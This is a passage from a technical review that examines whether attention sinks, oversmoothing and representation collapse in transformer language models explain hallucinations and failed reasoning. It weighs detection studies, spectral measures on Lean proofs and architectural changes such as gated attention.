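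This may partly explain where the paper finds its sinks. The highest-scoring token is nearly always in the prompt and is typically the special token at the start. Lower-scoring tokens often fall in the answer, especially in the maths problems, and tend to be spaces, punctuation or formatting marks. Accuracy improved most as $k$ rose from 2 to 5, so these lower-scoring tokens contain much of the useful information. Checking which of them receive attention from, for example, at least 20 later tokens would show how many are sinks in the usual sense.

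### Sinks that add something

The attention sinks that may protect a model from over-mixing have very short value vectors, so attending to them barely changes a token's representation. SinkProbe seems to rely on a different kind of sink, since Binkowski and colleagues report that its signal is strongest where a token both attracts attention and has an unusually long value vector.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They measured the length of the attention output at the tokens the classifier relied on, and compared wrong answers with right ones in each layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference peaked in the same middle layers where the classifier's weights were largest, on both datasets they plotted. In some other layers, the difference and the weights diverged.

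If the finding holds, it counts against the simplest version of the sink explanation, in which a model makes things up because idle heads don't attend to the relevant tokens. A head that attends to a sink with a long value vector is not idle, because it adds nearly the same large vector to every token that attends to the sink.

That could make tokens more alike, as in the earlier example of 64 tokens with a large shared vector. Consistent with this, Binkowski and colleagues suggest that heavier mixing in the middle and last layers may drive hallucinations. But they did not measure whether the tokens became more similar in those layers. The obvious next step would be to measure this on the same right and wrong answers. They describe sink scores as a correlational signal and leave future experiments to test whether changing the sinks changes the errors.

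It is also unclear whether hallucinations come with higher or lower AttentionScores. Strong sinks lower the score by drawing attention away from the diagonal. The SinkProbe paper accordingly says *LLM-Check* found lower scores for hallucinations, but *LLM-Check* flags high scores as a sign of hallucination.

### False answers look more spread out

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, came closer to testing collapse itself. They wrote short answers about multiplication, historical dates and counting words, introduced one kind of fault at a time, and ran the results through Llama-3.1-8B. A typical answer was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and a false version had a different number.

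They computed the AttentionScore, the matrix-based entropy of the token representations, and the Hidden Score, which also comes from *LLM-Check*. The Hidden Score is the logarithm of the volume that the token vectors span, divided by the number of tokens. It falls when the vectors point in similar directions and rises when they are long or spread out. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. A value above 0.5 means that the faulty answers tended to score higher.

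| Fault | Hidden Score | Entropy | AttentionScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong number, multiplication only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Badly wrong number, history only | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Badly wrong number, all subjects mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Answer repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

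The first three rows are the most relevant, because replacing one number with another barely changes the length. Token representations were more spread out in false answers than in true ones. If collapse caused these errors, the Hidden Score and entropy should have been lower for false answers. The difference was large for multiplication but nearly disappeared when the subjects were mixed, because the scores varied more between subjects than between true and false answers.

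The results in the last two rows seem to reflect differences in length. Repeating an answer makes the text longer, which raises the entropy and lowers the AttentionScore, as the arithmetic above implies. Cutting an answer short does the reverse. A detector with an AUROC of 0.08 ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so it would tend to flag coherent text instead of incoherent text.

Yeats and colleagues reduced the problem of mixed subjects by comparing each answer with six versions in which the number was slightly higher or lower. For small errors across all subjects, this raised the AUROC of the Hidden Score and entropy to 0.96 and that of the AttentionScore to 0.89. This works if the true number stands out from its neighbours, which presumably requires the model to know it, so the method may be much less useful for facts the model never learned.

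The experiment is limited because the model read these answers rather than writing them. Its internal state may reflect how unlikely a number is more than whatever leads a model to make one up. Still, the results do not support the idea that false answers come with collapsed representations.

### How labels and length inflate the scores

Of the collapse measures, effective rank has been tested most directly on answers that models wrote themselves. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that, without example answers in the prompt, effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.765 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B when correctness was based on word overlap with a reference answer. When GPT-4o-mini judged the meaning instead, the averages fell to 0.638 for Llama and 0.611 for Mistral.

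The drop matters because the judge agreed with people much more than word overlap did. Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the assessors was 0.72 and word overlap's was 0.14. However, the assessors considered about a quarter of the answers the judge flagged to be correct. SinkProbe's labels come from a newer judge, but similar errors probably affect them too.

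Word-overlap scores tend to be lower for long answers, even accurate ones. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes two accurate sentences about Paris, few of its words match. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the passing mark, whether or not they were true. Repeating an answer's sentences four times, which adds no information, raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 on one set of questions.

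This bias favors effective rank, which had a correlation with answer length of 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. The next table compares effective rank with two measures of length, using the judge's labels and prompts that included five example answers.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

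Effective rank was barely better at detecting made-up answers than counting tokens, and worse than counting them over ten attempts. A detector can perform only as well as answer length and still contain other information, but only comparing answers of equal length could show that.

This result also counts against a collapse explanation, which would predict a lower effective rank for false answers. False answers tended to be longer, and longer answers had a higher effective rank, so false answers in this test probably had a higher effective rank than true ones. They were also more spread out in Yeats and colleagues' experiment.

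### Not knowing, and guessing anyway

A made-up answer can have simpler explanations. If the name of the obscure novel's translator appeared once or never in the training data, no pattern of attention can supply it. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make up information about it. It also found that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

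Missing knowledge explains why the model can't give the right name, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of saying it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than declining to answer. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model would score better by declining.

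Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise before any such scoring, because a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones in its training data will sometimes produce false ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises this result as a lower bound on the rate of confident falsehoods. Later training can make the problem worse. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models learn to satisfy that preference.

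The company Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately from knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers the rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in the November 2026 tests, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second in factual accuracy. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

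A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters. The rate can also fall without a loss of accuracy. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which gave at least as many correct answers.

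These differences are hard to explain by a weakness that all transformers share. GPT and Gemini models both use the decoder design, in which attention tends to average tokens together. If this averaging were the main cause of made-up answers, we would not expect one model to guess almost fifteen times as often as another when it lacks the answer. Training that rewards or discourages guessing could easily produce such a gap.

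It isn't proof, though, because the companies do not publish the details of these models, which may differ in depth, normalisation and attention as well as in training. Trained weights also affect how much smoothing occurs, so two models with the same design may not be equally collapsed. The rate also covers only what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Smoothing could still be one reason it fails to retrieve a fact it has learned, after which training determines whether it guesses or declines. Researchers could separate these effects much better by training two copies of an open model, one to guess and one to decline, and measuring token similarity on the same questions than by comparing products from different companies.

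An unfamiliar name may change a model's attention, lengthen its answer and make the answer more likely to be false, without the attention causing the error. In that case, SinkProbe would be detecting hard questions. One way to check is to ask a model each question many times and keep only those it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If the detector can still pick out the false answers among answers of equal length, question difficulty can't be the explanation.

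## Spectral measures of valid and invalid reasoning

Proofs are a better test of oversmoothing than factual recall. A model can get a translator's name wrong because it never learned the name, but whether a proof is valid depends mainly on its own steps. If oversmoothing makes reasoning unreliable, token representations should be more alike in invalid proofs than in valid ones. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) found something closer to the opposite, using measures that combine attention with token representations.

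### From an attention matrix to a graph

These measures treat tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them. Take one head and four tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Tokens 1 and 2 form a pair with a strong link, and so do tokens 3 and 4. Noël averages the weights in the two directions of each link, averages the result over all heads in the layer, and builds a Laplacian:

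$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^\top), \qquad L = D - W$$

$D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$. The Laplacian in the previous section kept the causal mask, so its eigenvalues were its diagonal entries. This one is symmetric, and its eigenvalues depend on the whole pattern of links.

In the example, links within a pair have weight 0.35 and links between pairs have weight 0.05. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each belongs to a pattern of values across the tokens. The pattern for 0 is (1, 1, 1, 1), where all tokens have the same value. The pattern for 0.2 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which differs only between the pairs. The patterns for 0.8 differ within a pair, such as (1, −1, 0, 0). A large eigenvalue therefore means the pattern changes sharply between strongly linked tokens.

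Any token matrix $X$ with $N$ tokens is a mixture of $N$ such patterns. Let $p_m$ be the share of $X$'s energy in pattern $m$, with the patterns ordered from the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ to the largest $\lambda_N$. Noël uses four measures.

| Measure | Definition | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | $\lambda_2$ | Attention links all parts of the text |
| High-frequency energy ratio (HFER) | $\sum_{m>N/2} p_m$ | Tokens with strong links differ |
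| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_m p_m \log p_m$ | Many patterns share the energy |
| Smoothness | $1 - \dfrac{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top L X)}{\lambda_N \lVert X\rVert_F^2}$ | Tokens with strong links are alike |

The Fiedler value of the example is 0.2, and it would be 0 if no attention passed between the pairs. Of the four measures, only the Fiedler value does not depend on the token representations.

### Smooth tokens need not be identical

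Suppose each of the four tokens holds a single number.

| Token values | Average cosine similarity | HFER | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so every earlier measure of token similarity gives them the same value. But one is smooth over the attention graph and the other is as rough as possible, so smoothness over a graph is different from similarity across all tokens.

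They are related in one direction. The pattern in which all tokens are equal has a share of $1 - r^2$ of the energy, where $r$ is the relative distance from the mean token. HFER leaves that pattern out, so

$$\mathrm{HFER} \le r^2$$

If the tokens collapse to one vector, $r$ goes to zero, which makes HFER go to zero too. A high HFER therefore rules out collapse, but a low HFER doesn't imply it, as the second row shows.

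Spectral entropy also falls to zero in a complete collapse, because one pattern then holds all the energy. If oversmoothing explains bad reasoning, invalid proofs should therefore have lower HFER, lower entropy and higher smoothness than valid ones.

### What Noël measured

The proofs are for problems from MiniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The initial set had 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 invalid ones written by models. Noël ran the text of all 454 through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the measurements describe a model reading a proof, not the reasoning that produced it.

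For each model, Noël looked for the measure and layer that best separated the two groups. The effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, ranged from 2.09 for Mistral-7B to 3.30 for Phi-3.5-mini. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.99.

When the threshold was chosen on the same proofs it was tested on, the best single measure classified 85.9% to 95.6% of them correctly, depending on the model. Nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and threshold on one part of the data and tests them on another, gave 82.8% to 85.9%. A simpler split into training, validation and test sets gave 73.6% to 83.5%. Always answering "invalid" would score about 57%.

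The next table gives the average values for some of the layers that separated the groups best, counting layers from 0.

| Model and layer | Measure | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | HFER | 0.170 | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 26 | HFER | 0.236 | 0.405 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 15 | Spectral entropy | 3.007 | 2.550 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 25 | Spectral entropy | 1.824 | 2.450 |
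| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | Smoothness | 0.977 | 1.005 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, layer 22 | Smoothness | 0.384 | −0.144 |

HFER was lower for valid proofs than for invalid ones in every comparison that Noël lists, so valid proofs were smoother by this measure. This contradicts the prediction that oversmoothing causes bad reasoning. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, invalid proofs had an average HFER of 0.333. By the inequality, at least a third of their energy on average lay in differences between tokens, so their tokens had not collapsed.

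The other measures are less consistent than Noël's summary suggests. It describes valid proofs as having higher smoothness and entropy in all the models, but invalid proofs had higher smoothness in the middle layers of the Llama models. In Llama-3.2-3B, invalid proofs also had higher entropy at layer 25, but lower entropy at layer 27.

Some of the smoothness values are also impossible. The Laplacian has no negative eigenvalues, so the formula can only give numbers between 0 and 1, yet Noël reports averages of 1.005 and −0.144. Under the paper's formula, weighting heads by their total attention gives each head the same weight, so the result should match a plain average exactly, but the two versions gave effect sizes of 3.00 and 2.91. The code evidently departed from the printed formulas in at least some places. This makes the smoothness results hard to interpret, and the argument from HFER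 holds only if the code for that measure matches its definition.

### People wrote the valid proofs

In the initial data, a detector of human writing would have classified every proof correctly. People and models may use different commands, comments and layouts in Lean, and any of these differences could change attention.

Several results suggest that such surface differences account for part of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, HFER separated the groups almost as well at the first layer as at layer 30, with effect sizes of 2.88 and 3.00. The best measures for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B also came from the first layer, where a model has done little of the computation needed to follow an argument. The effect was largest, at 6.69, for proofs that consist of a single Lean command, which involve the least reasoning, and fell to 1.31 for proofs with at least seven commands.

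One of Noël's two controls for authorship compared 16 logically sound model-written proofs, which Lean had rejected, with 16 model-written proofs that contained real errors. Only the Fiedler value at the last layer reliably separated the two groups, with an effect of 1.30. Noël calls this result suggestive. The 16 sound proofs seem to come from a group that the detector had already classed as valid, which would make some separation likely.

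For the better control, Noël made 40 faulty versions of human proofs by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas, which damaged the logic but kept the human style. Average HFER in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.331 to 0.378, an effect size of 1.10. This increase of 0.047 is about two fifths of the corresponding gap between valid and invalid proofs in the main data, which was 0.118.

That is decent evidence that HFER responds to more than authorship. But deleting a step also shortens the text, and a wrong lemma makes the text less predictable. Harmless edits of the same size, such as swapping a lemma for another that works equally well, would show how much of the change in HFER comes from editing alone.

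Proof length could also affect the main comparison. Accuracy stayed between 91.1% and 97.8% across five groups of proofs sorted by length. This is reassuring, but if nearly all the proofs in a group were valid, a detector could score well by labelling every proof valid. Measuring AUROC within each group would avoid this problem.

### The detector helped to correct its own labels

Lean sometimes rejects a sound proof because it runs out of time or lacks a library. Noël therefore examined proofs that Lean had rejected but the detector had classified as valid, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them per model as valid. The main results use the new labels. Noël says the detector detects "Platonic validity", meaning logical coherence rather than acceptance by Lean.

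Two people then checked 51 relabelled proofs and agreed well with each other.

| Why Lean rejected the proof | Share |
|---|---|
| Sound, with minor structural problems | 37.3% |
| Missing libraries or other setup problems | 27.5% |
| Ran out of time | 13.7% |
| Incomplete, as the model itself admitted | 13.7% |
| Syntax or version problems | 7.8% |

Noël counts only the first two rows, or 64.8%, as logically structured proofs that Lean rejected for technical reasons. Timeouts and version problems could arguably count too. But about seven of the 51 proofs were incomplete, so they are not valid by any standard.

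The procedure also favours the detector, because it revisits labels only where a change would turn an error into a success. For Llama-3.1-8B, Noël relabelled 39 of the 454 proofs. If the final threshold put all 39 on the valid side, the detector's accuracy would fall from 94.1% to 85.5% under the original labels, while always answering "invalid" would score 66%. A fair correction would have people check a random sample of proofs without knowing how the detector classified them.

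### Other kinds of mathematics and other models

The effect size fell to 0.78, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, when Llama-3.2-1B read 227 solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. The Fiedler value was now the best measure. It classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the more common label. On a balanced set of 106 solutions, its accuracy was 68.4%.

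The threshold that gave 94.1% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B did not transfer to three other models, where it gave between 48.9% and 52.4%. Noël estimates that a new model needs about 50 labelled examples for calibration, although the best measure and layer also vary between models.

The result for Mistral-7B was different, with smoothness working better than HFER. Noël attributes this to the model's sliding attention window, which lets each token attend only to the previous 4,096. This explanation is doubtful because most of the proofs had fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the window excluded nothing in them. Training with the window may still have affected the model's weights.

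### Choosing among sixteen proofs

The most useful test avoids the problem of authorship. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and different scores then chose one of them.

| Score | Chosen proof correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | – |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Entropy of next-token predictions | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| Log-probability and HFER together | 37.1% | 0.988 |

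Log-probability, the model's estimate of how likely the text is, had a higher AUROC but was worse for choosing proofs. AUROC compares proofs of different problems, whereas choosing a proof requires ranking attempts at the same problem. A score that mainly distinguishes easy problems from hard ones could therefore have a high AUROC but be of little help in choosing. Noël suggests that HFER penalises fluent but incoherent proofs, which have a high log-probability.

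The combined score did best, so HFER seems to contain information that log-probability lacks. Phi-3.5-mini showed a similar advantage, 37.8% against 31.2%. But even if the test covered all 488 problems, the 4.4-point lead on Llama is only about 21 problems. Choosing the shortest of the 16 proofs would be a simple further comparison.

These results make HFER a promising way to rank proofs, but they do not identify a cause. The abstract mentions a causal ablation, but the paper reports no such experiment, and its limitations section calls the method a correlation-based diagnostic.

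### Number sequences

No independent team seems to have repeated the proof experiment. The closest later work is *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* by Bao, Qi and colleagues (August 2026). They gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers that were constant, periodic with a period of 2 to 64 steps, or chaotic. They defined their measures more carefully, leaving out the special start token, whose vector length could otherwise dominate HFER, and adjusting the Fiedler value for the size of the graph.

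In long prompts, simple sequences had lower HFER and better-connected attention than chaotic ones. Sequences that repeat every 64 steps at first resembled the chaotic ones. Their Fiedler value began to rise only after about 400 tokens, or about three full cycles. Shuffling the numbers greatly reduced the differences between sequences, so the measures depend on the order of the numbers as well as on which numbers occur. The broad pattern also appeared in Phi-4 and SmolLM3.

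This suggests another interpretation of Noël's result, that HFER reflects how predictable a text is to the model. Both a wrong lemma and the next number in a chaotic sequence are hard to predict. Ordinary prose and computer code had higher HFER than any of the number sequences, but that does not make them invalid. The high AUROC of log-probability on the proofs is also consistent with this interpretation, which does not explain why HFER worked better than log-probability for choosing among the 16.

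Bao and colleagues found the same broad trends with simpler measures that use only attention or only token representations, though the sequences were easier to separate with the graph. All the measures changed with prompt length, so comparing two groups of proofs with different lengths could be misleading.

### What an undirected graph leaves out

Averaging the two directions of each link discards information about which token attends to which. Suppose that in one head, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each give token 1 a weight of 0.3 and keep the rest for themselves. In a second head, token 4 gives 0.3 to each of the first three tokens, which attend only to themselves. After averaging, both heads form a star with links of 0.15 and Laplacian eigenvalues of 0, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6, so their Fiedler values are identical. But only the second head combines information from all four tokens in the last token,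 where the model makes its prediction.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. Any measure that depends only on the singular values of an attention matrix, or on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, gives the same score to the matrix and its transpose. The limit is less serious in a decoder, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, as they would in the transpose. However, the star example shows that some ambiguity remains.

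In their experiments, which concern hallucination rather than proofs, controlling for length lowered AUROC by up to 0.28. The direction of the signal also reversed between two datasets, as errors were associated with bottlenecks in attention on one and with overly diffuse attention on the other. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies Noël's graph construction to an agent's calls to external tools, which extends the method but does not replicate the result on proofs.

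### Representations that narrow during reasoning

The best evidence for a link between collapse and failed reasoning comes from a different measure, the effective rank of last-layer representations. In *Student Guides Teacher*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked this measure while models, mainly Qwen3-4B, worked through competition problems. They calculated it over windows of 64 tokens, which keeps the number of vectors constant. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, they compared the first 500 tokens of each attempt with the last 500.

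| Attempt | Average fall in effective rank |
|---|---|
| Correct, under 4,000 tokens | 4.8% |
| Wrong, under 4,000 tokens | 19.7% |
| Correct, over 5,000 tokens | 13.1% |
| Wrong, over 5,000 tokens | 27.0% |

Wrong attempts narrowed more than correct ones in both length groups, as a collapse explanation requires, although wrong and correct attempts may still differ in length within these broad groups. The comparison is between earlier and later stretches of text, whereas oversmoothing usually refers to a change between earlier and later layers. Wang and colleagues base part of their theoretical argument on Dong and colleagues' theorem, which covers attention without skip connections.

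Repetition is an obvious alternative cause of a fall in effective rank. A model that is stuck may repeat the same lines, and repeated words produce similar vectors. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), GPT-5 judged 4,800 solutions and found "reasoning collapse" in 50% to 83% of the incorrect ones, depending on the model and test. That term covers incoherence, repetition, loops, drifting off topic and runs of invented claims. Readers can see these faults in the text without measuring representations, and a fall in effective rank might only reflect them. To be evidence of anything more, the fall would have to appear before the text becomes repetitive, in attempts at the same problem.

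Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the narrowing. They cut off a failed attempt, inserted eight tokens from another model, chosen because they pointed in directions the first model was neglecting, and let the first model continue. On AIME 2025 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed, this raised the share solved within 16 tries from 35.3% to 70.6%. But under matched conditions, choosing the continuations with a model that scores individual steps raised it to 58.8%, so most of the gain did not require a geometric criterion. The inserted words may also have contained a useful idea.

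Other evidence points the opposite way. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz et al., 2026) counts how many directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance in a model's representations over a whole solution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 155 on 43 easy problems, where 96% of its attempts were correct, and 285 on 43 hard ones, where only 48% were. Smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. Hard problems usually lead to longer solutions, which can span more directions, so length may explain much of the difference.

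The two findings are compatible, because a long solution can cover many directions overall while each successive short stretch covers fewer. But they give opposite impressions of whether failure is associated with low rank, and which finding a study reports depends largely on the window used to measure rank.

Masoomi and colleagues also tested whether existing scores could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Over complete solutions, the AttentionScore at a fixed layer had an AUROC of 0.42 in the 0.5B model and 0.76 in the 7B model. These values fall on opposite sides of chance (0.5), so the direction of the score's relationship to correctness may change with model size, which makes it weak support for any single mechanism.

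### Larger models and brittle reasoning

Noël's seven main models have up to 8 billion parameters, and Masoomi and colleagues' models have up to 7 billion. Wang and colleagues tested their intervention on the larger Qwen3-32B, where it raised the share of previously failed problems that the model solved from 11.1% to 55.6% on AIME 2024 (consistent with a rise from one to five of nine problems) and from 21.7% to 34.8% on AIME 2025 (consistent with a rise from five to eight of 23). There are no comparable measurements of falling rank in right and wrong attempts for the strongest models, whose representations are not public.

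Those models have since become far better at mathematics. Noël motivates the study with a 2025 finding that leading models scored below 25% on olympiad proofs, and also cites a system that solved 99.2% of MiniF2F. By late 2026, AI models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. This progress makes it hard to argue that smoothing severely limits what transformers can work out. Smoothing could still cause occasional errors, even in models that can solve very hard problems.

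None of these studies directly tests brittle reasoning, in which an irrelevant change to a problem changes the answer. A proof may be invalid for many other reasons. A direct test would run a model many times on both versions of equivalent problems, such as the train problem with and without the colour of the carriages. If collapse causes the brittleness, then among pairs of equal length, the added detail should make tokens more alike where the answer changes but not where it stays the same. Researchers could run this test on any open model without human proofs or corrected labels.

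## What happens to failures when smoothing or sinks are changed

To find out whether smoothing or sinks cause errors, researchers have to change them and count the errors again. Many papers change them, but few were written to address particular errors. Su and colleagues, for example, list unstable training and trouble with low-precision numbers among the main reasons for removing sinks.

### A gate in place of the sink

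Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each attention head by a learned gate:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(xW_\theta)$$

Here $y$ is a head's output for one token, $x$ is that token's normalised representation and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A gate near zero can switch off the head's output, which removes the need for a sink.

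One experiment compared several gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are used for each token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Change | Attention to first token | Largest activation, average over layers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8% |
| Separate gate for every head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8% |
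| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2% |
| Gate that ignores the token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 | 59.0% |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1% |

Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, because adding as many parameters through more heads, or twice as many through more experts, helped less. Losing the sink doesn't explain all of it either, because the gate in the last row left the sink almost intact and still brought nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to non-linearity. The value and output matrices amount to a single linear step, and putting a non-linear operation between them lets a head compute functions that a linear step can't. Normalising each head's output, which is also non-linear, lowered perplexity to 5.85 without a gate.

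The gate also made training more stable. In one comparison of 48-layer models, the model without the gate failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated model got its best result at that rate.

The effect is larger at long context lengths. Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a gated one on 3.5 trillion tokens, then extended both context windows to 32,000 tokens with further training and to 128,000 using YaRN with no additional training. They tested both models on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks.

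| Length of test | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before YaRN, the ordinary and gated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did no visible harm to context use at lengths the model had trained on. After YaRN, which changes how a model encodes position, the ordinary model lost more than half of its score at that length. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a sink adapts badly to this change because it depends on attention scores having particular values. The gate largely prevents this failure of context use, which looks like a failure to adapt to the new position encoding. The attention figures don't show whether the tokens had become more alike.

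### Why removing the sink may leave its function in place

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink already works as a gate. If the sink has a value vector of zero and receives a weight $A_{\text{sink}}$, the head's output is

$$(1 - A_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_j v_j$$

where $\tilde{A}_j$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. A sink that takes 90% of the attention therefore does the same as a gate of 0.1. A gated model has lost the sink but kept the ability to switch heads off. Its good results are no evidence against the idea that sinks limit mixing, because the gate can limit mixing too.

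A third design keeps the sink but detaches it from any token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number for each head, which enters the total by which softmax divides:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

When $b$ is large, the weights on real tokens add up to much less than 1, so the head can attend to almost nothing. Gu and colleagues' artificial key with a zero value had much the same effect. Fu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 also uses a learned sink term, though its first token still receives substantial attention, and that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates.

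Fu and colleagues trained all three designs from scratch at 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. The learned sink and the gate beat ordinary attention by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on average over ten benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the learned sink's lead of 0.7 points depends on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test on which the ordinary model scored 47%, below chance. Without that test, ordinary attention would lead by 0.5 points.

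Confabulation has been measured in the gpt-oss models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and without web access, the larger model gave wrong answers to 78.2% of all questions and the smaller one to 91.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75.0%. OpenAI attributes the gap to the smaller models' more limited knowledge. These results show that being able to attend to nothing does not stop a model from making things up. Finding out whether it affects the rate would require comparing two copies of gpt-oss, one trained with the term that lets it attend to nothing and one without.

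### Spreading the work over more heads

In all three designs, Fu and colleagues found that a few heads contribute the most while many contribute very little. They added a training penalty for uneven use of heads, calculated from each head's average gate value, or from $1 - A_{\text{sink}}$ where there is no explicit gate. When they fine-tuned models that were already trained, they exempted the most active heads from the penalty to avoid disturbing what those heads had learned.

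| Model | Reasoning, without penalty | Reasoning, with penalty | Long documents, without penalty | Long documents, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 75.2 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.3 | 76.0 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 56.5 | 59.0 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Each figure is an average over six tests. The comparison is useful because both versions of a model start from the same pretrained weights, and because reasoning and context use are scored separately. Results on individual tests are less consistent. For example, LLaMA3.1-8B gained 8.8 points on HotpotQA but lost 4.5 on TriviaQA.

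The penalty's effect on smoothing is unclear. The penalty rewards evenness, which a model can achieve by making idle heads more active. More active heads mix more information between tokens. If this happened, the models improved while mixing more, the opposite of what we would expect if oversmoothing caused the failures.

### Weakening the sink in a finished model

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* is closer to a proper test because it changes a model's sink without retraining. Zeroing a tenth of the first token's coordinates slightly raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, while zeroing all of them drastically lowered it. The pattern across individual tests is stranger. The school maths column comes from a copy of the model fine-tuned on maths.

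| Coordinates zeroed | MMLU | Science questions (ARC) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 86.7% | 20.3% |
| 10% | 54.3% | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 54.2% | 86.3% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 20.9% |

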